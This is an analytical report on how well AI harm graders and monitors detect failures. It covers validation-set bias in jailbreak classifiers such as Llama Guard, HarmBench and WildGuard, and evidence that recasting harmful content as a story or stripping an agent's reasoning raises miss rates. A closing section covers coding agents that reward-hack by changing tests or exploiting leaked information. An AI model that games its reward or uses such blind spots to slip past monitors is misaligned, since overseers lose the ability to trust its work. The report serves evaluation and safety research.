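Engineers use the curve to find where an inspection stops being reliable. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the purpose of a test is to find the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest crack it can find. Engineers usually summarize the curve by the crack size at which the probability of detection reaches 90%. They estimate this size from a limited number of cracks, so they often report a cautious upper limit for it, which AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* defines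 as a 95% confidence bound. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that even then, inspectors may find only about nine in ten flaws of the "reliably detected" size.

A cheaper approach is to test a single size. If inspectors find 29 out of 29 cracks of one size, they can be 95% confident of finding at least 90% of such cracks, since a system that found only 90% would get all 29 less than 5% of the time. NASA has used this fixed-size approach to qualify vendors. The US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, and one objection in *POD Analysis* is that a result for one size doesn't show how steeply detection falls off for others. Similarly, running a grader on 29 blatant failures doesn't show an evaluator how steeply detection falls off for subtler ones.

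Cracks that inspectors sometimes find and sometimes miss provide the most information about the curve relating crack size to the probability of detection. Cracks so large that inspectors always find them, or so small that they never do, add little. *POD Analysis* also advises extreme caution in extending the curve beyond the sizes tested.

The Department of Defense handbook rejects the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a popular way of summarising detectors, for a related reason. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. Drawing it requires a single distribution of signals from flaws, but the distribution changes with flaw size, so the engineer has to choose one. The same objection applies to an ROC curve for a harm grader, because whoever draws it chooses a case mix when they choose the failures.

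An evaluator needs to know f as well as the detection curve D. *Joint estimation of the flaw size distribution and pod function* explains that deciding how often to inspect an aircraft requires both the detection curve and the size distribution of cracks that nobody has found yet. D is uncertain because experiments on test pieces can't fully reproduce the conditions of real inspections, and f is even harder to estimate.

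The analogy with metal is also limited because engineers can measure a crack's size, while the conspicuousness of a harm has no agreed unit. The handbook requires a measure of size on which similar flaws produce similar signals. Even for cracks, size may not be enough. One of the handbook's examples combines inspection data from four disks into a single "average" curve that doesn't represent any of them. A grader could likewise have different curves for malware and medical advice. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, warns that curves calculated by averaging performance data may be too optimistic for many uses, and suggests basing them on the lower end of the results instead.

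### Sets built from failures already found

Evaluators commonly build a validation set from failures that someone or something has already found. This makes the mix too easy, even if nobody intends it, because those failures are disproportionately the ones that are easy to find.

Suppose a second grader searches the 10,000 outputs for the 100 failures. It has the same sensitivities as our grader, 95% for blatant failures and 30% for subtle ones, but its errors are independent of our grader's. On average, it finds 38 blatant and 18 subtle failures. Human reviewers confirm all 56, and the evaluator uses them to measure our grader's sensitivity. Our grader flags 95% of the 38 blatant failures (36.1) and 30% of the 18 subtle ones (5.4), for a total of 41.5 out of 56. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 74.1%, although its true sensitivity across all 100 failures is 56%.

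The general formula is short. A failure enters the validation set with probability s, and our grader then flags it with probability s. Writing E for the average over all the real failures,

Measured sensitivity = E[s²] / E[s] = 0.415 / 0.56 = 0.741

The overstatement equals the variance of s divided by its mean, here 0.101 / 0.56 = 0.181. It is zero only if every failure is equally easy to catch.

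The evaluator may then estimate the total number of failures. Our grader caught 56 real failures, and an evaluator who believed it caught 74.1% of them would calculate 56 / 0.741, or about 76. The estimate would leave out the other 24. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate an animal population by marking animals and trapping again, because animals that avoid one trap tend to avoid the next.

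Whether the measured sensitivity is too high or too low depends on who finds the failures. If r is the probability that the search finds a failure, the measured sensitivity becomes E[rs] / E[r]. When reviewers read a random sample of outputs and recognise every failure in it, r is the same for all kinds of failure, and the formula reduces to E[s], the real sensitivity. Suppose instead that experts look specifically for subtle harm, and find 80% of subtle failures but only 50% of blatant ones. They find 48 subtle and 20 blatant failures, of which our grader flags 33.4 on average. Its measured sensitivity is 49%, which is too low, so the implied total is 114 failures instead of 100.

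The figure of 74.1% depends on the two graders making independent errors within each kind of failure. If we know that a failure is subtle, learning that the second grader caught it must not change our estimate of the chance that the first one will. Two language models trained on similar text could easily fail this condition. For example, they might both notice subtle failures that contain a certain word and both miss the rest. The Department of Defense handbook describes a similar problem in AIDS screening, where repeating the test on people with a positive result would not solve the problem of false positives, because the tests would not be independent.

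The overstatement is larger when the two graders tend to miss the same failures. If their verdicts have correlation ρ within each kind of failure, the measured sensitivity in our example is 0.741 + 0.259ρ.

| Correlation within each kind | Measured sensitivity | Implied number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74% | 76 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 64 |
| 1 | 100% | 56 |

In the last row, both graders catch the same failures, so the evaluator would conclude that our grader misses none, although it misses 44 of the 100.

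Further filtering also makes the set easier. Suppose a careful evaluator accepts a failure only if two independent graders, with the same sensitivities as ours, have both flagged it. Blatant failures make up 40% of all failures, 68% of those flagged by one grader and 87% of those flagged by both. Our grader's measured sensitivity would be 86.5% on the doubly filtered set, close to the 88.5% on the set we assumed to be 90% blatant.

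Double filtering has occurred in police research. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines the evidence that specially trained officers can tell whether someone has taken drugs. In a study by Compton, other officers had already identified the drivers as impaired and arrested them. The investigators then screened the drivers again and included only those whose impairment was apparent in a cursory exam. A laboratory study by Bigelow shows why this selection matters. For every drug given at more than one dose, the trained officers were less accurate with people who had taken the lower dose. Bigelow nevertheless highlighted the results for high doses, which were three and six times the usual prescription.

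## How validation sets come to hold mostly blatant harms

To build a validation set for a harm grader, developers choose prompts, collect a model's responses, select which responses people will label, and set a rule for resolving disagreements between labellers. Each step can remove subtle failures, even though developers rarely intend to validate on easy cases. The history of four well-known graders from 2023 and 2024 illustrates this.

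*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier from Meta that labels both prompts and responses. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, includes its own classifier. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader that scores how much a response would help an attacker. Most of its test responses came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation tool from the Allen Institute for AI.

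| | Source of the outputs | Size | Labellers | Rule for the label | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard (Inan and colleagues) | Opening prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, with responses from a Llama model | 13,997, a quarter of them for testing | Meta's in-house red team | None described | AUPRC 0.945 for prompts, 0.953 for responses |
| *HarmBench* classifier | Responses of many models to attacks | About 600 | People, number not stated | Majority | 93.2% agreement |
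| StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues) | Responses of four models to 60 harmful requests | 1,361 | Five hired labellers | Median rating | Average error 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| WildGuard (Rao and colleagues) | Synthetic prompts with model responses | 1,725 | Three per item | Majority; items without one dropped | F1 of 75.4% for harmful responses |

None of these headline figures measures sensitivity alone. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a grader's performance across all thresholds. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Agreement doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Rao and colleagues, who reused the *HarmBench* responses, count 273 harmful ones among 602. The classifier disagreed with the reviewers on 41 of the 602, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 85%, if all 41 were misses, to 100%, if all were false alarms.

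An average over all outputs can hide misses too. Souly and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation tool, whose average error was 0.197, lower than the 0.262 of a judge based on GPT-4. On responses that people had rated at least partly harmful, the tool's error was 0.761 and the judge's was 0.212. The reported averages imply that only about a quarter of the responses were harmful at all, so the tool could miss most of the harm and still have the lower average error.

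### Requests that are plainly harmful

A validation set can contain only the failures its prompts bring out. Souly and colleagues kept 92 of the 1,311 prompts in seven earlier collections and added 221 of their own. They wanted prompts that leading models refused and that had answers a person could easily check. They removed prompts that models readily answered, and dropped whole topics, such as lobbying, for the same reason.

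Discarding requests that models answer anyway makes sense for a benchmark of jailbreaks, because those requests can't test one. Many of the discarded prompts were also harmless or badly written. But a model may give a harmful answer without a jailbreak because the request looks innocent, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 5. Requiring answers to be easy to check also tends to exclude subtle harm. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the responses would not spread dangerous knowledge. Harm that only a specialist would notice is unlikely to meet that criterion.

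Inan and colleagues took only the first prompt from each conversation in Anthropic's data, which excludes harm that builds up over several turns. Criminal planning accounts for 58% of the 7,447 responses they labeled harmful, and violence and hate for another 26%. Only 96 responses concern suicide and self-harm, so a random quarter of the data would contain about 24 of them. Llama Guard could have missed all 24 with little effect on its overall score.

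Llama Guard's AUPRC for prompts was 0.945 on Meta's test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. Case mix is only one possible reason for the drop. ToxicChat also defines harm differently, and about 13% of its prompts are harmful, compared with 48% in Meta's test set. AUPRC tends to fall when harmful prompts are rarer, even if the grader catches the same share of them.

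Developers can also write the failures themselves, or have a model write them. Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts in 13 risk categories and collected responses. A model told to write a harmful prompt about fraud will probably produce something recognisable as fraud. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may not match what people really type. To make the set harder, they included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and disguised many prompts with jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. WildGuard's F1 for harmful responses was 81.5% with plain prompts and 68.4% with disguised ones.

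However, the researchers found the disguise tactics by searching real conversations for queries that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as potentially harmful. In their own tests, that tool had an F1 score of only 6.8% on disguised prompts, so the search would have tended to find disguises that had failed to hide the harm.

### Outputs that a grader has already flagged

*HarmBench* used its classifier to choose which responses people would label, taking some that the classifier had flagged as harmful and some that it had passed. This gives a balanced set, but it can introduce verification bias. If the classifier passes more responses than it flags, reviewers see a smaller share of the harmful responses it missed than of those it caught, which raises the measured sensitivity unless the evaluator weights the results.

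*HarmBench* also used its validation set during development, so the set was not a fresh test. It tuned a GPT-4 prompt until the verdicts agreed well with the human labels, then used GPT-4's verdicts to train the smaller classifier over 15 rounds, and accuracy on the same validation set rose steadily. It separately tested one kind of disguise, in which an uncensored model opened with a refusal and then went on with the harmful behaviour. The classifier was right in 95.7% of these cases.

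*A Coin Flip for Safety* takes selection by a grader further by labelling only flagged outputs. Its researchers put 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench* to four open models, using five methods of attack. The simplest was to ask directly, while others added optimised strings of text, had a second model rewrite the request, or tried up to 10,000 variations of it. The StrongREJECT grader scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

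The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, a total of 6,642 (the paper also gives 6,442). Labellers judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work. They rated 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. By these counts 22% were harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for the two groups. More than three-quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were therefore false alarms.

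The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The *HarmBench* classifier performed close to chance, correctly grading 45% of the responses that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave to direct requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma-27B. Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful did not help much. Another grader, JailJudge, had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a harmful response above a harmless one, depending on the attack used on Llama-3.1-8B.

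Some requests were much easier to judge than others. When the researchers kept only the 41 easiest, average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Some of that rise may be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to pick the easiest requests and to measure accuracy. The same cases tended to be hard for every grader. One grader was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on responses that all the others had got wrong, and another fell from 54% to 17%. Agreement among the graders was not a sign of accuracy, since on several requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

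We can learn little about misses from this experiment, because every harmful response in the set is one that StrongREJECT caught. Such a set also tends to favour failures that other graders catch, for the reason given in the formula for failures already found. Every harmless response is one that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, and a grader with similar weaknesses will wrongly flag many of the same ones. The near-random accuracy is therefore partly a spectrum effect among the harmless responses, and the same graders could do much better on ordinary refusals.

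The paper's correction has the same limit. It multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of flags that were correct, which in one comparison moves the most successful attack to last place. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures.

The researchers ignored unflagged outputs because of the cost, since nearly all of them were refusals or irrelevant text. Sampling them would have been informative but expensive. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 misses among 100,000 unflagged outputs.

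### Reviewers who disagree or miss the harm

An output is counted as a failure only if reviewers recognise it as one. *HarmBench* required a response to be an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, and did not count responses that were vague, very short, or harmful in some other way. These responses could stay in the set as negatives, so a grader that flagged one would appear to have raised a false alarm.

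Rao and colleagues dropped items on which no two of their three annotators agreed. This probably removed few items, because an item was dropped only if one annotator chose "harmful", another "harmless" and the third "unsure". The annotators agreed only moderately on harmful responses, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.50 (zero is no better than chance and one is perfect agreement), so many of the final labels may have been decided by two votes to one.

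The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can matter a great deal. Suppose the reviewers read all 100 failures from the earlier example, 40 blatant and 60 subtle. Each reviewer recognises 95% of the blatant failures and 60% of the subtle ones, independently of the other reviewers and of the grader. The grader again catches 95% of the blatant failures and 30% of the subtle ones.

| Rule | Failures labelled harmful | Blatant share | Measured sensitivity |
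| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect labels | 100 | 40% | 56% |
| One reviewer | 74 | 51% | 63% |
| Majority of three | 79 | 51% | 63% |
| Keep only unanimous verdicts | 47 | 73% | 77% |

Majority voting recovers a few subtle failures here, but only because more than half of reviewers would recognise each one. If each reviewer recognised 30% of the subtle failures, a majority would recognise only 22%. Requiring unanimity does the most damage because it removes most of the subtle failures from the denominator while making the labels look more trustworthy.

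In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question whether human judgments should be the standard for automatic judges. They point to vague instructions, undefined criteria and confusion about what expertise reviewers need. They also cite research in which uncertainty among the human labellers artificially raised an automatic judge's correlation with them.

Evaluators often try to correct reference labels by rereading the outputs on which the grader and the reviewers disagree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a careful version. Its grader had missed 74 responses that a reviewer had labelled as successful jailbreaks and flagged 10 that the reviewer had labelled unsuccessful. Reviewers judged all 84 again without seeing the earlier label or the grader's verdict. They confirmed 58 of the 74 misses, relabelled the other 16 as unsuccessful, and decided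 that 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks.

The second reading was clearly worthwhile, since 16 of the 74 apparent misses turned out to be labelling errors. But it could only reduce the number of misses, because nobody reread a harmful response that the first reviewer and the grader had both passed as harmless. Rao and colleagues checked their labels in a similar way, by inspecting the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. Rereading a random sample of the agreed cases as well would give an estimate of how many failures both had missed.

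Using a second grader to find the errors may not solve this, because graders can fail on the same items. *HarmBench* includes a second classifier, trained from a different base model on half the training data. It reports 41 errors for the main classifier and 51 for the second, with 26 in common, and treats this overlap as small. If the errors were independent, we would expect only three or four in common. Some of the 26 may be mistakes in the human labels, and others may be harms or near-harms that confuse both classifiers.

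### Balanced sets and rare failures

Many validation sets are about half harmful, although failures are much rarer in ordinary use. This doesn't by itself distort the sensitivity of an automatic grader that scores each output separately, because sensitivity depends only on the failures, and the other items in the set don't affect how the grader scores them. The proportion can matter if the developer uses the set to choose a threshold, or if the grader scores several outputs at once.

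How an evaluator balances a validation set can still change its case mix. Souly and colleagues found that few of their jailbreaks worked on the three models they had chosen, so they added Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety restrictions. Dolphin often gave detailed, harmful answers, which supplied the failures they needed. A model that complies openly may produce more obvious failures than a well-trained model that fails only occasionally.

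Human reviewers are different, because what they have seen so far affects what they expect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught most of these errors when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many were hasty responses. But Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that the effect persisted in simulated baggage screening. They attributed it to people requiring more evidence before reporting a target, not to people becoming less able to see it.

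Reading transcripts differs from searching images, so the size of the effect may differ too. If reviewers do become more reluctant to report harm when it is rare, the detection curve implies that their sensitivity will fall proportionally more for subtle failures than for blatant ones. In our example, raising the threshold for reporting harm by half a standard deviation would lower sensitivity to blatant failures from 95% to 87%, and to subtle ones from 30% to 15%. A reviewer's sensitivity on a balanced set may therefore overstate their sensitivity when monitoring ordinary use, and reference labels from a long run of mostly harmless outputs may leave out more of the subtle failures.

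### What evaluation reports disclosed in 2026

Evaluation reports from 2026 give more detail about validation, but many still omit sensitivity by type of failure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes 859 labelled responses from 12 systems under 10 attacks. The responses all derive from 15 original prompts, so the set covers few kinds of harm for its size. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the narrower questions of whether a response legitimised or enabled harm. A single reviewer labelled the other 819. MLCommons used the set to refine the attacks and choose the graders, so it would not be an independent test of the graders' accuracy.

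The validation in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that use websites, avoids several of these problems. The researchers drew a random half of the attacked runs, 1,584 in all, regardless of the judge's verdict. When reviewers disagreed about a run, they discussed it until they agreed and kept it in the set. On 90.7% of runs, the judge agreed with them about whether the attack had succeeded, but that figure doesn't show how many successful attacks the judge missed. Both the judge and the reviewers also knew the attacker's goal and the exact condition for success, which would have made harm easier to spot than in an ordinary transcript.

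*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) shows how misleading a single accuracy figure can be. It compares graders on two sets with human labels, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. The second excludes refusals, so a larger share of its responses are ambiguous. StrongREJECT's accuracy rose from 89.5% on the first set to 93.0% on the second, but its F1 fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. These figures imply about 23 errors for every 100 correct flags on the first set and 35 on the second. Accuracy rose because the second set contained many more harmless responses, which the grader mostly passed.

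Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives the overall recall, or sensitivity, of its cyber classifiers, but the company chose the mix of cases used to measure it.

### The case for clear-cut sets

Evaluators have good reasons to prefer clear cases. If competent people can't agree on whether a response is harmful, an apparent miss by the grader may be the reviewer's error. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, 16 of the 74 apparent misses were reviewer errors. Adding many doubtful cases could make a good grader look bad and leave its developer with no way to improve it.

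Clear cases also make scores comparable. Souly and colleagues wrote specific questions with checkable answers because vague ones had helped researchers exaggerate how well their jailbreaks worked. A common method at the time counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and it overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on their scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to reverse the human ranking of jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39, while their fine-tuned grader reached 0.90. *A Coin Flip for Safety* released its easier requests as a benchmark, also to make scores comparable, and published a separate test made up of 971 of the responses that most graders got wrong.

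A set of clear cases can be the right tool for comparing attacks if the grader's errors are similar for each attack. To estimate how many failures a system produces, however, an evaluator needs to know the grader's sensitivity to the failures that actually occur, including those that a benchmark would leave out because people find them hard to judge.

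## Which failures harm graders miss

Few evaluators have measured how often a grader misses each kind of failure. Most of the evidence comes from small audits, in which people check a sample of a grader's verdicts, and from experiments that change one feature of a harmful output while keeping the harm. Researchers have also built benchmarks for reward hacking, which is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The miss rate was under 2% in one audit, but a grader in one experiment missed 70% of the harmful outputs.

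### Three audits of language-model graders

The lowest miss rate comes from the audit in *SARSteer*, which covered five audio-language models' responses to spoken requests, with and without the paper's defence. The labellers did not know which model had produced a response or whether the defence was on.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* tested three models with requests in English and Hausa about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and locally made guns. Two safety experts labelled a sample of the responses.

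In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question calls for treating demographic groups differently, for example when a Catholic diocese hires a director of religious education. Training made the answers more accurate but some of the explanations more harmful. In one example, the trained model correctly answered that the diocese may favour Catholics, then added that Catholics understand morality better than other people. The grader compared explanations from before and after training, and an explanation that had become more harmful counted as a failure. Two researchers made the same comparison for 200 pairs without knowing which model had written which explanation.

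| | *SARSteer* | *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Pan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Failures | 186 | about 195 | 102 |
| Missed | 3 (1.6%) | 26 (about 13%) | 20 (19.6%) |
| Harmless outputs | 314 | about 75 | 98 |
| False alarms | 43 (13.7%) | 10 (about 13%) | 15 (15.3%) |

The miss rate in the middle column is about 13%, or 26 of roughly 195 harmful responses. The paper's figure is 9.6% because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses. Dividing the false positives by only the 75 or so harmless responses likewise raises their rate from the reported 3.7% to about 13%. According to the paper, the 3.7% suggests that the grader is rarely too strict, but by this calculation the grader misjudged about the same share of harmless responses as harmful ones.

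The 20% miss rate for DeepSeek-Chat is probably too low. Pan and colleagues sampled 100 pairs that DeepSeek-Chat or a second grader, GPT-4, had flagged, and 100 that neither had flagged. As a result, DeepSeek-Chat had flagged 49% of the sample, while the full audit confirmed harm in 435 of 1,624 pairs, or 27%. The sample therefore contained too few unflagged pairs, where the misses are.

Reweighting the sample gives a rough idea of the difference. Of the 103 pairs that DeepSeek-Chat passed, 20 were failures. If the same share holds for the 1,189 pairs in which the full audit did not confirm harm, they contain about 231 failures. The 435 confirmed pairs would contain about 368, so the miss rate would be about 39%. However, the full audit sent DeepSeek-Chat only the pairs that a toxicity classifier had already flagged. If DeepSeek-Chat would have flagged some of the others, its own miss rate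 is between 20% and 39%.

### Strictness, kind of harm or reviewers

Strictness alone probably does not explain the low miss rate in *SARSteer*, although the paper describes its grader as conservative. A stricter grader misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, yet all three graders wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless outputs, between 13% and 15%. If DeepSeek-Chat's scores for failures and for harmless pairs follow bell curves of equal width, we estimate that it would have had to flag about 60% of the harmless pairs to bring its miss rate down to 1.6% through strictness alone. Comparisons between the audits are inexact because the harmless outputs in one may be harder to judge than those in another.

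The kinds of harm differ more clearly. The requests in *SARSteer* were mostly openly harmful, such as asking how to make a fake bank statement, so the grader mainly had to tell compliance from refusal, which its developers had trained it to do. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, some harmful responses opened with a refusal and then helped anyway, and others withheld key details but still gave enough to act on. The explanations in Pan and colleagues' audit contained nothing as easy to recognise as compliance with a criminal request.

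Responses that refuse a harmful request and then help with it look much like the false alarms in *SARSteer*. All 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on preventing the crime. A grader that flags any discussion of the topic after a refusal will catch the harmful responses but also flag the harmless ones. A grader that gives more weight to the refusal will tend to miss the harmful responses.

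The measured miss rate also depends on the reviewers' judgment. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69. If each called about 72% of the responses harmful, they disagreed with each other on about 33 of the 270, nearly as many as the 36 on which the grader disagreed with them. In Pan and colleagues' audit, a kappa of 0.72 implies that the two researchers initially disagreed on about 28 of the 200 pairs. The grader disagreed with their final labels on 35. Other reviewers might therefore have sided with the grader on some of the apparent misses. But a harm that both reviewers overlooked would not be counted as a miss, so the measured rate could also be too low.

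These three audits can't separate the explanations completely, because the grader, the harm and the reviewers all changed together. But the similar false alarm rates make it unlikely that strictness accounts for most of the difference.

### Implicit and explicit harm

Pan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Chat's 20 misses typically involved implicit harm. For example, an explanation might treat a prejudiced premise as fact without using harmful language.

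The audit does not report how many of the 82 failures the grader caught were implicit, so we can't calculate an exact miss rate for implicit harm. If all 20 misses were implicit, the rate was at least about 20%, because the sample contained only 102 failures in total, and it would be 50% if only 40 of those 102 were implicit.

Pan and colleagues cite an earlier example of this pattern, a 2023 study in which language models could identify explicit hate speech but struggled with implicit forms. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence about how often a current grader would miss such harm.

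### The same harm in a different style

Implicit harm may differ from explicit harm in several ways, such as its topic and how serious it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving graders the same harm in different styles. They started with 100 responses from a public dataset, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human labellers. A language model then rewrote each response as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. Human labellers who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten responses. Their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

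| Grader | Original: missed of 50 | Bullet points | News | Story | False alarms of 50, original to story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 to 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 to 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 to 9 |

Presenting the same harmful content as a story tripled the *HarmBench* classifier's miss rate, from 12% to 36%, and raised ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%. Rises this large are hard to attribute to chance, because the graders judged the same 50 harmful responses each time. WildGuard's rise, from 2% to 12%, comes from only five additional misses. Llama Guard 3's miss rate did not rise in any style.

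The three graders that missed more harmful stories also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, so the narrative style seems to have lowered their harm scores for both kinds of story. This has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Llama Guard 3 changed in the other direction, with more false alarms and one fewer miss. A developer could catch some of the missed stories by using a lower threshold for narrative text, but this would also cause more false alarms.

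On the original responses, ShieldGemma missed 25 failures and Llama Guard 3 missed 2, although they raised similar numbers of false alarms (5 and 6). A different threshold would not explain this gap. Part of the reason may be that the two graders use different definitions of harm.

New wording may also have contributed to the rise in misses, but it is not enough to explain it. Eiras and colleagues point out that three of the graders came out after the public dataset and may have been trained on it or on similar data, in which case rewriting a response would take away an advantage. But the bullet points were just as new to the graders as the stories, and they barely changed the number of misses.

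Disguised prompts also lowered WildGuard's F1 in its developers' 2024 test. That drop is harder to interpret, because F1 reflects false alarms as well as missed harms, and disguising a prompt can change both the response and how easy that response is to judge.

### Unfamiliar requests and long conversations

A grader may also miss failures because they come from requests unlike those in its training data. Llama Guard's lower score on prompts from real users is consistent with this, but the definition of harm and the share of harmful prompts also differed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested graders on unusual outputs, but only on failures that another grader had already caught.

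*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* chose its requests to cover harms that Western benchmarks tend to omit. Its grader's 13% miss rate could be due to unfamiliarity with these harms. The validation results don't separate English from Hausa, or local fraud from other harms, so the grader may have missed familiar and unfamiliar harms equally often.

Long conversations can be hard to grade for two reasons. First, the grader has more text to search for a harmful passage. *Classifier Context Rot*, a 2026 paper cited in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), reports that monitors perform worse as the context gets longer. Second, a conversation may be harmful even though no single message is, as when a user collects a dangerous set of instructions one harmless-looking step at a time. A grader could be good at finding a harmful sentence in a long record and still miss this kind of harm. To measure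 how often it does, evaluators need labels for whole conversations, but developers have often validated graders on single exchanges.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacks can be difficult to detect because the work may look competent and the score is high. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) assembled 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, which average 26 messages, and three software engineers reviewed them. The engineers rejected about 19% of the sessions overall, and a larger share of those involving subjective kinds of hack, such as gaming a measure of code complexity. The final set may therefore over-represent hacks that people agree on more easily.

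The best grader that Deshpande and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 score of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. They describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but neither figure is a sensitivity. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hacked sessions and the F1 for clean ones, and a grader that flagged nothing would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 37% on single sessions. It raised no false alarms, but Deshpande and colleagues describe its recall as extremely poor.

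Deshpande and colleagues also compared how well graders named different kinds of hack after detecting them. Scores were between 60% and 95% for hacks visible in the structure of the code, such as changing the tests, and between 0% and 40% for hacks that depend on meaning and context, such as using leaked information. These scores are not detection rates, because a grader could detect every use of leaked information and still score zero by calling it something else.

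The three best graders gave the same verdict on 90.9% of sessions, which suggests that they missed many of the same hacks. Repeated runs of one grader always agreed about tool abuse, although it was among the kinds of hack that graders were worst at naming. The runs agreed only 57% of the time about runtime manipulation. A verdict that changes from run to run suggests that the hack is near the threshold on the detection curve, but a constant verdict is less informative because the grader may be always catching the hack or always missing it.

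*Terminal Wrench* (2026) does report sensitivity. The researchers had GPT-5.4 score 3,632 hacked runs and 2,352 legitimate runs for suspiciousness. At the threshold where 5% of legitimate runs would set off a false alarm, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning. It caught 44% of the same hacks after the researchers removed the agent's commentary and left only its actions and their results.

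The AUC, a broader measure of performance, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate run. An evaluator who saw only the two AUC values would probably not guess that the miss rate had tripled.

The researchers also tried rewriting the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking. AUC fell most, by 0.04 and 0.03, for two kinds of hack that closely resemble legitimate work: oversimplifying an algorithm and exploiting a loophole in the task's constraints. The results for the stripped runs show that even modest falls in AUC like these can accompany a large rise in misses.

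*BenchShield* (2026) found much worse performance in a small test. A language model judged whether an agent had hacked the reward, based on the task, the record of the agent's actions and the outcome. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. The percentages fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 clean runs, with 26 misses and 25 false alarms.

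The model flagged clean runs more often than hacked ones, which is worse than guessing. *BenchShield* concludes that the record of the agent's actions alone doesn't contain enough information. The project also used the code that computed the reward, records of whether an attempted hack had affected the score, and the task's configuration to settle its own labels. An agent may try something suspicious that has no effect on its score, or do something that looks ordinary but changes the score because of a flaw in the scoring code.

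The large gap between this result and the 82% in *Terminal Wrench* is a reason not to quote a single miss rate for reward hacking. The two tests used different hacks and different evidence. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark that would allow finer comparisons because it separates hacks that work on many tasks from hacks that exploit how one task is measured. The benchmark also separates hacks that agents produced naturally from synthetic ones, which would help show whether results from synthetic sets, such as Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, carry over to real agents.

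### Why graders miss them

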